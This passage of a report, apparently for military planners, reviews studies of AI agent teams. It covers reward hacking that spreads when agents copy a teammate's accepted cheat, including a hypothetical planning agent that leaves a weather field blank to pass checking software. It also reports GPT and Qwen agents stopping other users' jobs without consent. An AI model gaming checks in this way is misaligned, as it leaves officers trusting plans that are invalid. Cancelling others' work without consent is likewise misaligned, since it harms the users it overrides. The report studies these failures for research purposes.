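The effect has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, another study that Vaid cites found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than an OpenAI model. In networks of 256 agents, a single planted cheater raised cheating to 30 percent after three rounds, but every agent followed the rule on the next problem. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. The OpenAI incident suggests that agents also start cheating on their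 own outside such experiments, though it too happened during a test.

An air force would face the risk in any shared log that marks plans as valid. Suppose one planning agent discovers that the checking software approves any plan whose weather field is blank. If the log shows that agent's plans as approved, other agents may start leaving the field blank, and an officer would see a growing number of plans marked valid.

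The committee did not discuss reward hacking, at least in the chapters where one would expect it, so it also did not consider that reward hacking could spread this way. It came closest when it asked for research on trust in large networks of agents and on how distrust might spread through reputation. Vaid's result suggests that researchers should also study how bad methods spread, because agents can copy a teammate's work without trusting the teammate.

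### Diffused responsibility

Teams of agents can also do worse than a single agent when none of them cheats. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team used the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

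Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $4,000 each for treatment, plus $500 for each of the other 73 patients, for an average of at least $1,445 per patient. In a second task, building a news recommender, the agents had to weigh getting more views against avoiding misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's average safety score was than the single agent's.

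| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12–17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12–17 |

The most capable model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An organization therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave by testing its members separately or by testing the team on a different task.

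Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency to each other. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between the team and the single agent. The evidence was weaker on the news task, where the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another Claude model classified the behaviors from transcripts, so its errors could affect these results.

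It was often reasonable for each coding agent to stay within its assigned part of the program, since it was following instructions and rewriting other agents' work could cause other problems. But nobody had been assigned to make sure the whole system was safe.

The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who had authority to change any part of the program. Group chats, mutual reviews, and telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system's safety did not reliably help. The last of these results complicates the committee's advice that teammates' roles should overlap so they can back each other up. Overlap may be useful when a member is absent, but it can also let each member assume that another will act.

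The committee wrote that very little was known about how to divide work in large, changing teams while keeping enough backup, and it raised the issue only as a research question. Its warning about confusion over who is in charge concerned people and machines, not groups of agents.

### When everyone has their own agent

In a multi-domain operation, each unit might have its own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a civilian version of this arrangement in 77 scenarios. It compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The users had different goals and had to share a resource that could not satisfy everyone.

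The table gives results for two Claude models as a share of the best possible outcome. The teams in it could exchange messages.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers' release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic's appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

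In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The tanker example in the committee's framework suggests that each agent will selfishly protect its own user's share. This happened to some extent when agents shared a computing budget. The GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. But the runs with such interference usually had better overall results, perhaps because cutting less important jobs left more of the budget for others.

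Many of the other failures were problems of coordination rather than cooperation. As teams sharing the budget grew from four to 16 agents, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the group bookings, someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only about half to two thirds of cases.

At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could share information only through patient notes and the calendar than when they could also message each other directly. This fits the committee's remark that teammates sometimes need to communicate implicitly.

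Which remedies worked also depended on the setting. In the budget task, adding a team lead helped. In the group bookings, putting a lead in charge of the final order made almost no difference, but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages helped. With that rule, Opus 5 honored the request in 73 percent of runs that had previously failed, compared with 46 percent when the researchers reran them unchanged. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71 to 95 percent, above the single agent's.

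This is the problem the committee came closest to predicting. It expected units' goals to conflict and asked for research on AI as a coordinator for large teams. The results support that proposal when one agent can see everyone's needs. In a military operation, secrecy rules may prevent this, and the Army and the Air Force might not accept the same coordinator. Their agents would then have to resolve conflicts directly with each other, as the teams in the experiment did.
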